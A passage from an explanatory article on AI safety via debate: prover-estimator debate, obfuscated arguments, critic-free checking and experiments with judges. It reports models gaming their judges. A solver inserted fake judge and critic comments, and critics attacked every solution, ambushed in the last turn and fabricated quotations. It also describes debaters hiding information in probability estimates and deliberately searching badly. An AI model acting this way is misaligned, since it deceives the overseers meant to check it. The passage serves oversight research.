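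Bob can find any mistake because he can redo every step himself. For a computation of T steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T, even if the dishonest debater uses far more computing power. The judge's work doesn't grow with T, but it can still be large. If people's judgements vary, the judge has to sample them repeatedly, and Holland and colleagues' formula requires more than 19 million samples to settle one disputed step. That number comes from a proof, and a practical version might need far fewer.

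The main drawback is the amount of work required of the arguer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a debater defending a large software change would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. Alice could save effort by writing only large steps and expanding the one that Bob disputes, but this brings obfuscation back, because a dishonest Alice can choose large steps that neither debater can evaluate. Under the rules, Bob gets no credit for saying that one of these steps must be false but that he doesn't know which.

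### Estimating instead of accusing

Prover-estimator debate, which the same three researchers introduced in 2025, gives Bob that credit. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice splits the claim into subclaims that together settle it.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim, which may depend on whether earlier subclaims are true.
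4. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. The debate moves to that subclaim and repeats from step 2, until the claim is simple enough for the judge to check.

Alice can earn points in three ways. At the start, she gets a small reward if her answer matches the result of a coin toss weighted by Bob's first probability. At each split, she gains points if Bob's estimates for the subclaims don't fit his estimate for the claim they came from and she predicted the direction of his error. At the end, the judge checks the last claim, and she gains points in proportion to Bob's error in the direction she predicted. She loses points for a wrong prediction. Bob's score is always the negative of hers.

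The payoffs grow by a fixed factor, ρ, from each stage to the next, so a dishonest Bob can gain a little early on but loses more at the end, when his estimates are compared with the judge's verdict.

### A program with two modules

Suppose a judge must decide whether a program with two modules is free of backdoors, but has time to inspect only one module. Alice claims that the program is clean and splits this into two subclaims, one for each module. Let ρ be 2, so the payments at the three stages are at most 1/4, 1/2 and 1.

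Now suppose both debaters know that one module contains a backdoor, but neither knows which. Bob gives the program a 0% chance of being clean and each module a 50% chance, and says that exactly one module is bad. Alice earns nothing at the start, because she always loses the coin toss. She earns nothing at the split either, because Bob's estimates are consistent.

Alice then picks the first module and says 50% is too low. If the judge finds the module clean, she gains 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and if the judge finds the backdoor, she loses 0.5. Since she is guessing, her average score is zero. If she had admitted there was a backdoor, she would have earned 0.25 at the start and could have called the rest of Bob's estimates about right.

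| The program | Alice's answer | Bob's estimates that it is clean | Alice's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a backdoor nobody can locate | Clean | 0% overall, 50% for each module | 0 |
| Has a backdoor nobody can locate | Not clean | 0% overall, 50% for each module | 0.25 |
| Is clean | Clean | 100% overall and for each module | 0.25 |
| Is clean | Clean | 0% overall, 50% for each module | 0.5 |
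| Is clean | Clean | 0% overall, 100% for each module | 0.5 |

Bob's average score is never positive in this example, but training only needs Alice to do better by telling the truth than by lying. In the last two rows, a dishonest Bob casts doubt on a clean program and loses 0.5 instead of 0.25, either because the judge finds a clean module that he doubted or because his own estimates conflict. A dishonest debater who raises a plain complexity objection against a sound argument faces no such penalty.

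The example depends on Alice not knowing where the backdoor is. If she knew it was in the second module and Bob didn't, she could falsely call the program clean, send the judge to the first module and earn 0.5. A commenter raised this problem under *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post that summarises the protocol. Irving replied that the debaters must have similar abilities, and that Bob may need access to Alice's reasoning. If Alice were a much stronger model, she could make arguments that Bob had no defence against.

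### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem has two halves. Let d be the number of times the debaters split a claim before the judge checks one. The first half concerns an honest Alice, who always does at least this well on average, whatever Bob does:

1 / ρ^(d+1)

This requires an argument made of subclaims that Alice can answer correctly. The argument must also be stable, meaning that if Bob's estimates for the subclaims are each off by at most e, the probability of the conclusion is off by at most ρ × e.

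The other half limits what Alice can gain by lying. If she answers a share c of questions correctly, Bob has a strategy that holds her average score to at most

c / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η can be as small as the researchers like if Bob has enough computing power. With one split and ρ = 2, an Alice who is always right earns at least 0.25, and one who is wrong about a tenth of the questions earns at most 0.225 plus η.

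Alice should therefore answer honestly if Bob responds well to whatever strategy she adopts. If she can answer the subclaims for at least 99% of questions, her argument is stable for at least 99%, and the other tolerances are equally tight, she answers fewer than 5% of questions wrongly.

Bob can achieve this with incorrect probabilities, as long as Alice can't detect the errors in his estimates. In the proof, he starts by treating all combinations of answers as equally likely. Whenever a test based on Alice's abilities shows that his estimates are too high or too low on average, the proof shifts them in the right direction. After a limited number of corrections, no such test finds an error, so Alice's predictions about his errors earn her almost nothing.

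This proves that a good Bob exists but doesn't show how to build one. Each correction uses the true answers, which nobody has in a real debate. Ordinary training would have to find a similar strategy by itself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her.

The computation Bob needs also grows quickly with the number of subclaims. The bound in the proof includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. This is awkward because arguments often become stable by drawing on many pieces of evidence.

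The guarantee covers average scores over many questions, so the score in one debate does not show whether Alice's answer was right. Researchers would instead look at her average score. If it stayed below what an honest debater would average, they would know that training had not succeeded.

### Why some true arguments lose

Suppose the program has 100 modules instead of two, all of them clean, and researchers have set ρ at 4. With one split, an honest Alice should earn at least 1/16, or 0.0625. Bob falsely says that exactly one module has a backdoor and that it is equally likely to be any of them. He gives the whole program a 0% chance of being clean and each module a 99% chance.

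Bob is completely wrong about the program but only one percentage point off about each module. His estimates are consistent with each other, so Alice earns nothing until the final check, when she gains 0.01, barely more than the zero she would get by lying. Setting ρ to 100 would satisfy the theorem, but the guaranteed reward for honesty would fall to 1/10,000.

A robust argument does better. In the example where two-thirds of the papers support a claim, Bob's estimate for at least one paper has to be off by at least 25 percentage points to make the claim look certainly false. Alice picks that paper and gains at least 0.25.

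Brown-Cohen and colleagues say they need stability "only for usefulness, not safety". The half of the theorem that limits a lying Alice does not require the argument to be stable, so an honest Bob can still beat a false argument that depends on every step. But an honest Alice loses her guarantee if her argument is unstable, even when it is sound and both debaters know the answer.

The arguer may be able to make the argument stable by adding evidence, such as several tests of each program feature, and using the majority result. But the tests must fail independently, because a shared mistake can lead a majority of them to support a false claim, and the protocol doesn't check for this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say that safety depends on independence when debaters use this method. In their general construction, the number of independent pieces of evidence also grows exponentially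 with the depth of the argument.

The original theorem required errors to shrink as they moved up the tree. Suppose a conclusion holds if at least two of three subclaims are true, and Bob gives each a 90% chance. If their failures are independent, the conclusion has a 97% chance. But Bob can say that the subclaims fail in pairs, with a 5% chance for each of the three pairs. Each subclaim still has a 90% chance, but the conclusion has only an 85% chance. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the theorem to allow for such combinations and let errors grow by a factor of up to ρ, which is 1.5 in this example.

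### Objecting that an argument is too sensitive

Li and colleagues turned the same condition into an explicit objection. Alice splits a claim into subclaims and marks each one true or false. Bob then calculates a score for how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her marks. The score is 100 if the conclusion needs all of 100 subclaims to be true, and about 4 if it needs only a majority and two-thirds are marked true. If the score is above an agreed limit, Alice loses at once.

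If the score is within the limit, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using weights from the same calculation. If the limit is 4 and Alice's conclusion is false, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a false subclaim, and at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false leaf after three splits. Repeating the debate 191 times would catch a wrong answer about 95% of the time. By contrast, a tree with 99 subclaims at each split has 970,299 leaves after three splits.

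This protocol improves on prover-estimator debate in two ways. First, Bob needs to understand how the argument fits together, but he doesn't need to know which subclaims are true or to adapt to Alice's strategy. Second, the guarantee covers each question separately. An honest Alice with a suitable argument never loses, so if the judge finds a single false leaf, Alice has claimed something untrue.

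Li and colleagues prove a limit for judges who only check leaves, so no protocol can do much better without another source of information. They suggest that further progress might come from using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice. A complexity objection is meant to use this ability, since it depends on whether a capable opponent would have found a flaw.

### How these rules differ from a complexity objection

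| | Complexity objection | Prover-estimator debate | Li and colleagues' protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the critic has to say | That nobody could find a flaw within the debate | How likely each subclaim is | That a few errors could overturn the conclusion, or else which subclaim to examine |
| What the judge has to assess | How hard a flaw would be to find | Whether the estimates fit together, and one simple claim | Whether the sensitivity calculation is right, and one simple claim |
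| Which true answers lose | Those whose defender can't show that an opponent would find a flaw | Those with only unstable arguments | Those with only arguments above the sensitivity limit |
| What it guarantees | Nothing proven | Honesty pays on average | Honesty pays on every question |

Both formal protocols also require Alice to be able to answer the subclaims in her own argument.

A long mathematical proof does badly under both formal protocols because it depends on every step. Under the complexity rule, the arguer can still defend the proof by showing that mistakes would be easy to find. The complexity rule could therefore let arguers defend some true answers that they can't defend under the formal protocols, but only if the judge can tell how hard it is to find mistakes, which the formal protocols don't require.

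The rules also differ in how they handle doubt. Under the complexity rule, an objector makes one claim about the whole argument, which the judge must accept or reject. Bob can instead express any degree of doubt through his probabilities, and how much he loses by doubting a true claim depends on what the judge finds at the end. This solves much of the problem of false objections when the argument is stable. When it is unstable, Bob can divide his doubt among so many claims that he loses almost nothing, as he did with the 100 modules.

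### Whether the result solves the problem

In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes called the 2025 paper's technical work impressive but did not think it should much change people's views on whether obfuscation threatens debate. She also found the paper's title, which promises to avoid obfuscation, a bit misleading.

Jacob Pfau, one of the researchers behind a 2025 safety case based on debate, asked why. He suggested that even if Barnes already knew that obfuscation threatened only true answers, the paper could still be significant news to most other people who knew of the problem. Barnes replied that she had always seen it this way. The 2020 post was about how to tell certain honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and obfuscation can always be guarded against by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She did not think the new protocol solved the examples in that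 post.

Irving agreed with her first comment, and he and Brown-Cohen had already written in their post that the paper doesn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments. The remaining disagreement is about how surprising the result should be. The theorem achieves more than ignoring suspicious arguments, because it protects stable arguments from a dishonest critic. But it doesn't solve the original problem of distinguishing a sound argument that depends on every step from an obfuscated one.

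Barnes also hoped that obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct or because debaters usually have a short, stable argument for what they know. She thought the debaters in her physics experiments might have done better by using more independent lines of evidence. But debaters don't always have a short argument. An AI system might learn to translate between two languages from separate texts in each, and know that a translation is right without having a compact argument for it.

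The other hope is a protocol that can determine whether the debaters would know which branch contained a flaw. Barnes thinks this knowledge separates the proof that a number is not prime from the obfuscated argument about its factors. Such a protocol would let judges trust some long arguments that are unstable but easy to search.

Pfau suggested a way to study how often stable arguments exist. Two debaters see a textbook proof that the judge can't see and argue about whether the book uses one theorem to prove another. A dishonest debater can offer another correct proof, so the honest one has to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in such a debate.

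### Checking an arguer without a critic

Two papers from 2026 drop the critic. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs one of the two AI systems to be truthful. Their method has a single system prove to a weaker checker that it carried out a computation correctly. One example is a system that drafts a long legal contract when people can review only a few passages.

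The method works if the computation is robust, meaning that changing a small share of its human judgements wouldn't change the result. Random checks are then likely to expose a false result. Another version doesn't need robustness but requires human judgements to follow a simple mathematical formula.

Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, reduce the work of checking by saving the AI system's state and restoring it before each question. The restored system has no record of earlier questions, so it can't adjust its answers to fit them. In a test with up to 67 million judgements by an image classifier, the checker typically examined about 76. The method saved time only on computations with more than about seven million judgements.

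In these papers, safety depends on the computation being robust. If it isn't, a false result may rest on a single false judgement that random checks are likely to miss. Prover-estimator debate relies on Bob to cast doubt on such an argument, and Li and colleagues let him show that it is too sensitive. A protocol without a critic doesn't need a truthful opponent, but someone else then has to establish that the computation is robust.

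### A first attempt at training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play prover-estimator debate about long reading passages. The prover and the estimator both started as copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, which is very small by current standards. Larger models judged the final claims.

Neither debater learned much. The estimator was correct about 60% of the time, with no clear improvement, and the prover's behaviour hardly changed. In a sample debate between models with three billion parameters, the prover's subclaims were barely related to the original claim, and the estimator gave every subclaim a probability near 50%. A version with eight billion parameters took four days to train and did no better.

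Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural, because incentives that work in theory may not produce good behaviour through ordinary training. Their experiment can't rule out simpler explanations, since the models were weak, the debates were shallow and the verdicts on final claims were noisy. They also trained the estimator directly on the larger models' verdicts, whereas the original protocol scores Bob only through his contest with Alice. They did not test obfuscated arguments, so the results are better evidence of how hard the protocol is to train than of whether its defence works.

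### What a safety case still needs

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists a solution to obfuscated arguments as one of four things needed to show that training rewards the right behaviour. The others are debate itself, good human input and a guarantee that training explores enough strategies. To show that the system has learned this behaviour, the sketch relies on continued training during use, and it claims this is enough only where individual mistakes do little harm.

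Prover-estimator debate meets part of the obfuscation requirement because it removes the reward for false arguments that nobody can check. The system must also be able to answer useful questions, which depends on how many true answers have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that the safety case still has "a lot more holes to fill".

One of these is systematic error by the human judge. Suppose people always rate negative-sounding claims as improbable. A commenter on the 2025 post pointed out that Alice could choose subclaims that exploit this bias. Bob would then have to disagree with either the judge or his own earlier estimates, and he would lose points either way. Irving replied that a systematic bias could make the result unsafe even if people checked every branch of the argument. Some protocols might resist certain kinds of bias, but he called this a big issue that needs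 more work.

Debaters might also hide information in their arguments. Holland and colleagues show how this could happen in doubly-efficient debate. A debater can send the judge information unrelated to the question by shifting its probability estimates too little to lose the debate. The amount of hidden information can grow with every round. They propose checking for estimates that keep leaning the same way. This limits the method but gives the judge more work, and it does not rule out other ways of hiding information.

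## What experiments show about judges, long arguments and trained debaters

No published experiment appears to have let debaters object that an argument is too complex to check and measured how often judges uphold the objection. Guan and Hou trained models to play prover-estimator debate, but the estimator expresses doubt through probabilities and never raises that objection. The closest evidence comes from experiments, most from 2026, on how critics behave once training rewards them for winning and on what sways a judge.

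### Critics that object to everything

Kenton and colleagues first trained their Gemini model to solve maths problems with no critic, and it soon learned to mislead the weaker model that judged it. It added comments written as if by the judge, or by a critic that had found no fault. By 30% of the way through training, it did this about 90% of the time. The judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, a failure known as judge hacking. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and then held steady. Training on the correct answers, the best case, reached 77.3%.

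An opponent therefore helps, but this critic soon stopped being honest. In three of the four debate runs, it was instructed to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded anything, even though roughly three-quarters of the solutions were correct.

The fourth run used the instructions closest to a complexity objection. A critic who found no error was only supposed to point the judge to the part that most needed attention. After training, this critic behaved like the others, attacking every solution and quibbling over the wording of the problems. It scored points only when the solver lost, and this incentive outweighed the instructions.

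A critic with these incentives would find a complexity objection very useful, because the critic can raise it without naming a mistake. Telling debaters to object only after an honest search for mistakes would probably not work for long.

In a post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues describe critics that wrote in bold and capitals and insisted there was a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". They argue that a dishonest critic is mostly acceptable, because they discard the critic after training and keep only the solver's first answer. A parallel experiment they discuss, which used a smaller open model and easier maths problems, partly supports this. The critic learned to make spurious criticisms and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions, but the solver's accuracy still rose.

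This can happen because training compares the solver's attempts with one another. Suppose the judge rejects 80% of correct solutions and 95% of wrong ones. Correct solutions still win four times as often, so training favors them. But if the judge upholds complexity objections against 95% of both sound and obfuscated long arguments, training doesn't favor the sound ones. The solver would learn to avoid long arguments, which is harmful when no shorter argument exists.

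### Objections saved for the last turn

Some debates in the parallel experiment had four turns, and the critic spoke last. The critic learned to say at first that the solution looked correct, then denounce it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. In the training runs, this late attack often called the solution inadequate in harsh language without identifying a real error, although *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* treats the tactic as saving the best point for last.

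A complexity objection would work well as this kind of ambush, because the judge can't check it quickly and an arguer with no turns left can't offer a shorter argument. American policy debate deals with late attacks by banning new arguments from the last four speeches and giving the final speech to the side with the burden of proof. In the comments on the same post, Ethan Elasky, a former competitive debater who now studies AI debate, suggests that debaters should have to make each argument in their first speech or in direct response to something new. Under that rule, a debater would have to raise a complexity objection as soon as the arguer presented the argument.

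An honest debater may need to search for a flaw before concluding that nobody could find it. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) reports a related problem. To save money, the researchers gave the critics no private space to think. A critic would often name several supposed flaws, realise that they were not flaws, and only then settle on a real one, by which time the judge was very suspicious. An honest debater who attacked three steps without success and then called the argument too complex would probably make the judge suspicious too. Debaters should therefore be able to search privately before they speak.

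### Whether a reply helps the judge

The complexity rule lets the arguer answer an objection before the judge decides. Kenton and colleagues published one debate that resembles this exchange. The solver had found two numbers x and y for which x^y = y^x. The critic named no error but asked the judge to examine a passage of calculus carefully. The solver replied that the calculation was standard and the criticism baseless. The judge correctly sided with the solver, even though the researchers had weakened it by preventing it from reasoning at length. This is only one example, and it was easy to judge because the solution included a short check of its answer.

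Across many debates, the evidence on whether replies help is mixed. In the same experiment, letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more reliable, and the solver then became almost as accurate as it was with the stronger judge and no reply. In early tests with the stronger judge, replies made no difference.

Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, then favouring those the judge scored highest. Without a critic, this lowered accuracy on programming problems. Adding a critic prevented the drop. Adding replies raised accuracy further on programming problems and on puzzles about patterns in grids, but lowered it on formal mathematical proofs. The main tests covered only 28 questions.

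*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested eight sets of models and tasks in programming, logic and maths, and let the critic choose whether to agree with the solution. In five of the eight, judges who heard both the solver and a critic were 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate than judges who heard only the solver. The study found no benefit from replies.

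These judges often relied on the critic instead of checking the solution themselves. With one pair of Qwen models, the judge's recall was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Part of the drop occurs because critics tend to be wrong about harder questions. But a judge like this might uphold a complexity objection just because the critic is usually right, which is reasonable if the critic is free to agree but dangerous if it scores points only by attacking. The weakest judges summarised the arguments without checking them and made elementary arithmetic mistakes when they did check. Such judges are unlikely to estimate correctly how hard it would be for someone else to find a flaw.

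Recognizing a correct answer is also easier than persuading a judge of it. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues trained the critic using the correct answers, and it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too resistant to changing its verdict. An honest debater could have the same trouble convincing a judge that an opponent would have found any flaw in the argument.

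### How judges respond to length

Kenton's judge, which critics overwhelmed with long messages, was an AI model, but people may have a similar weakness. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, showed each of 369 people one debate in which AI debaters accused two different suspects in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to exploit a known bias. Some versions were longer and added a supporting reason, while others used jargon, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the judge's opinion.

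Together, these changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not that side was right. Length had the largest estimated effect, at 11.1 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.8 to 22.3, so chance could explain it. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary wordiness may have a smaller effect.

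The judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This seems to contradict the advantage that trained critics gained by speaking last, but the difference may come from the stories rather than the speaking order. The experiment used only four stories, and the truthful side always spoke first in two and second in the other two.

Short debates can help people judge more accurately. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments before and after they read a debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Reading a single AI advocate, which might be arguing for either answer, produced no improvement. Results for AI judges were mixed. For example, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4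 fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall was not statistically significant. Debaters were told to use at most 100 words in each of three turns, so a whole debate ran to about 600 words, and none of the arguments was long enough to need a complexity objection.

Having the arguer write in short, simple steps did not avoid the problem in one experiment. Kenton and colleagues told a solver, working without a critic, to number its steps and keep each one brief so that the judge could check them separately. Accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell faster. The researchers suspect that the format took effort away from the maths.

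### When a model hides a mistake on purpose

Kenton and colleagues also told the solver to give wrong answers and to hide a subtle mistake where neither the critic nor the judge would notice it. At first the solver did this clumsily, sometimes giving an answer that its own working didn't support. As training went on, it solved the problems correctly despite the instruction, apparently because that was an easier way to win.

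This is encouraging for debate in general, but it is weak evidence about obfuscated arguments. The solver knew where its mistake was and the critic could redo the whole problem, neither of which is true of an obfuscated argument.

### Why hidden stories say little about long arguments

Earlier experiments gave the debaters an advantage by hiding a text from the judge. In 2023, Michael and colleagues ran debates at New York University between human debaters, who could quote from the hidden story. Judges picked the right answer 84% of the time. They decided when to stop and could end a debate while still unsure.

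Anthropic's training runs that year used the same kind of question but made the judge choose between two answers. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* reports that the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7% during training, while a judge who saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. The researchers trained the judge as well as the debaters, so the improvement doesn't show that the arguments alone became more helpful. The debaters also never saw each other's arguments, so neither could object to what the other said.

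In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) wrote that earlier attempts to train debaters, including Anthropic's, had not significantly increased judges' accuracy. They reported the first significant increase, again on questions about long texts that only the debaters could read.

In all these experiments, the judge could have understood the text but wasn't allowed to read it. One quotation could settle a question, and Anthropic's software marked whether each quotation came from the story. If a debater misrepresented the plot, an opponent who had read the story could find the passage that proved it. With an obfuscated argument, the opponent has no such passage to point to. Success in these experiments therefore shows that debaters can bring useful evidence to a judge's attention, but not that a judge can recognise when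 a search for a flaw is hopeless.

These experiments also don't settle whether judges should be able to leave a debate undecided. Kenton and colleagues report that some early training runs that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic. They give no figures, so this is weak evidence against making "undecided" the default, but it is consistent with Barnes's worry that draws weaken the reward for honesty.

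### How debaters learn what judges like to hear

In the comments on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, David Africa, a former debate tournament champion and judge, recalls that debaters misused buzzwords such as "structural reasons", or spoke very quickly, because judges rewarded both. Africa had also run a few experiments with AI debaters and thought they behaved similarly. Elasky adds that the most competitive American formats have become games in which debaters often don't discuss the official topic.

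"Too complex to check" could easily become another buzzword. If judges upheld the objection whenever a debater made it fluently, training would teach debaters to make it fluently. Their opponents would learn stock replies, such as "any competent reader would have noticed a mistake".

A judge could ask for details, such as which steps the objector examined and why the search could not go further, but debaters might learn to invent these as well. With the weakened judge, the critics in Kenton's study fabricated quotations from the solutions they criticised, and the judge often believed them. A record of the objector's private search would be harder to fake than a summary written for the judge. But if judges rewarded records of failed searches, a debater could learn to search badly on purpose. To detect this, researchers would need to give the same argument to other copies of the model and see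 whether they also failed to find a flaw.

### A test of the complexity objection

A direct test needs long arguments whose soundness the researchers know and the judge doesn't. The counting game from the OpenAI research could supply them, because the debaters know the total for a long interval but not which of the smaller counts are wrong. Researchers could pair each obfuscated argument for a false total with a sound argument for a true one, using the same wording and number of steps. Each debater would argue in some debates and object in others. The arguer would always speak last, so that the objector couldn't raise a point too late for the arguer to answer.

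Besides matched pairs, the test needs long arguments in which debaters can find mistakes, because a complexity objection can be correct even when the argument is sound. Researchers could identify such arguments by planting errors, as before, and counting how often other debaters found them.

| | Debaters could find a mistake | Debaters could not find a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Sound argument | Reject the objection | Uphold it, although the answer is true |
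| False argument | Reject it, and let the opponent name the flaw | Uphold it |

The researchers would then measure how often the judge upholds the objection in each of the four cases. A judge who applies the rule correctly will uphold the objection much more often in the right-hand column. Comparing the two rows of that column shows how many true answers the rule blocks for each false one.

Being able to tell the cases apart may not be enough to make the objection worthwhile. In the earlier count of 100 questions, 20 true answers needed long arguments and 50 false ones had obfuscated arguments. Upholding every objection gave 80 right answers. Suppose debaters could in fact have found any mistake in the 20 sound arguments, and the judge upholds 20% of the objections to them and 70% of those to the obfuscated ones. The total is then

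30 + 20 × 0.8 + 50 × 0.7 = 81.

This judge can clearly tell the arguments apart but gets only one more question right than a judge who upholds everything. If the judge upheld 90% of the objections to obfuscated arguments instead of 70%, the total would be 91.

The experiment would need about 95 rulings of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 50% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference between 55% and 45% would take about 390 of each, more than the whole sample in the detective-story experiment.

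Two further comparisons would show what the judge is responding to. The first would compare the short, two-step argument about RSA-2048 with a long proof in which mistakes are easy to find. A judge who upholds the objection more often against the long proof is probably ruling on length. The second would attach the same fluent objection to arguments that the judge could check in a minute. A judge who still upholds it is responding to the objection's wording.

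Finally, the researchers should train both debaters under the rule and repeat every measurement with new arguments. A judge who can recognise justified objections at first may lose that ability once the debaters learn what a successful objection sounds like.
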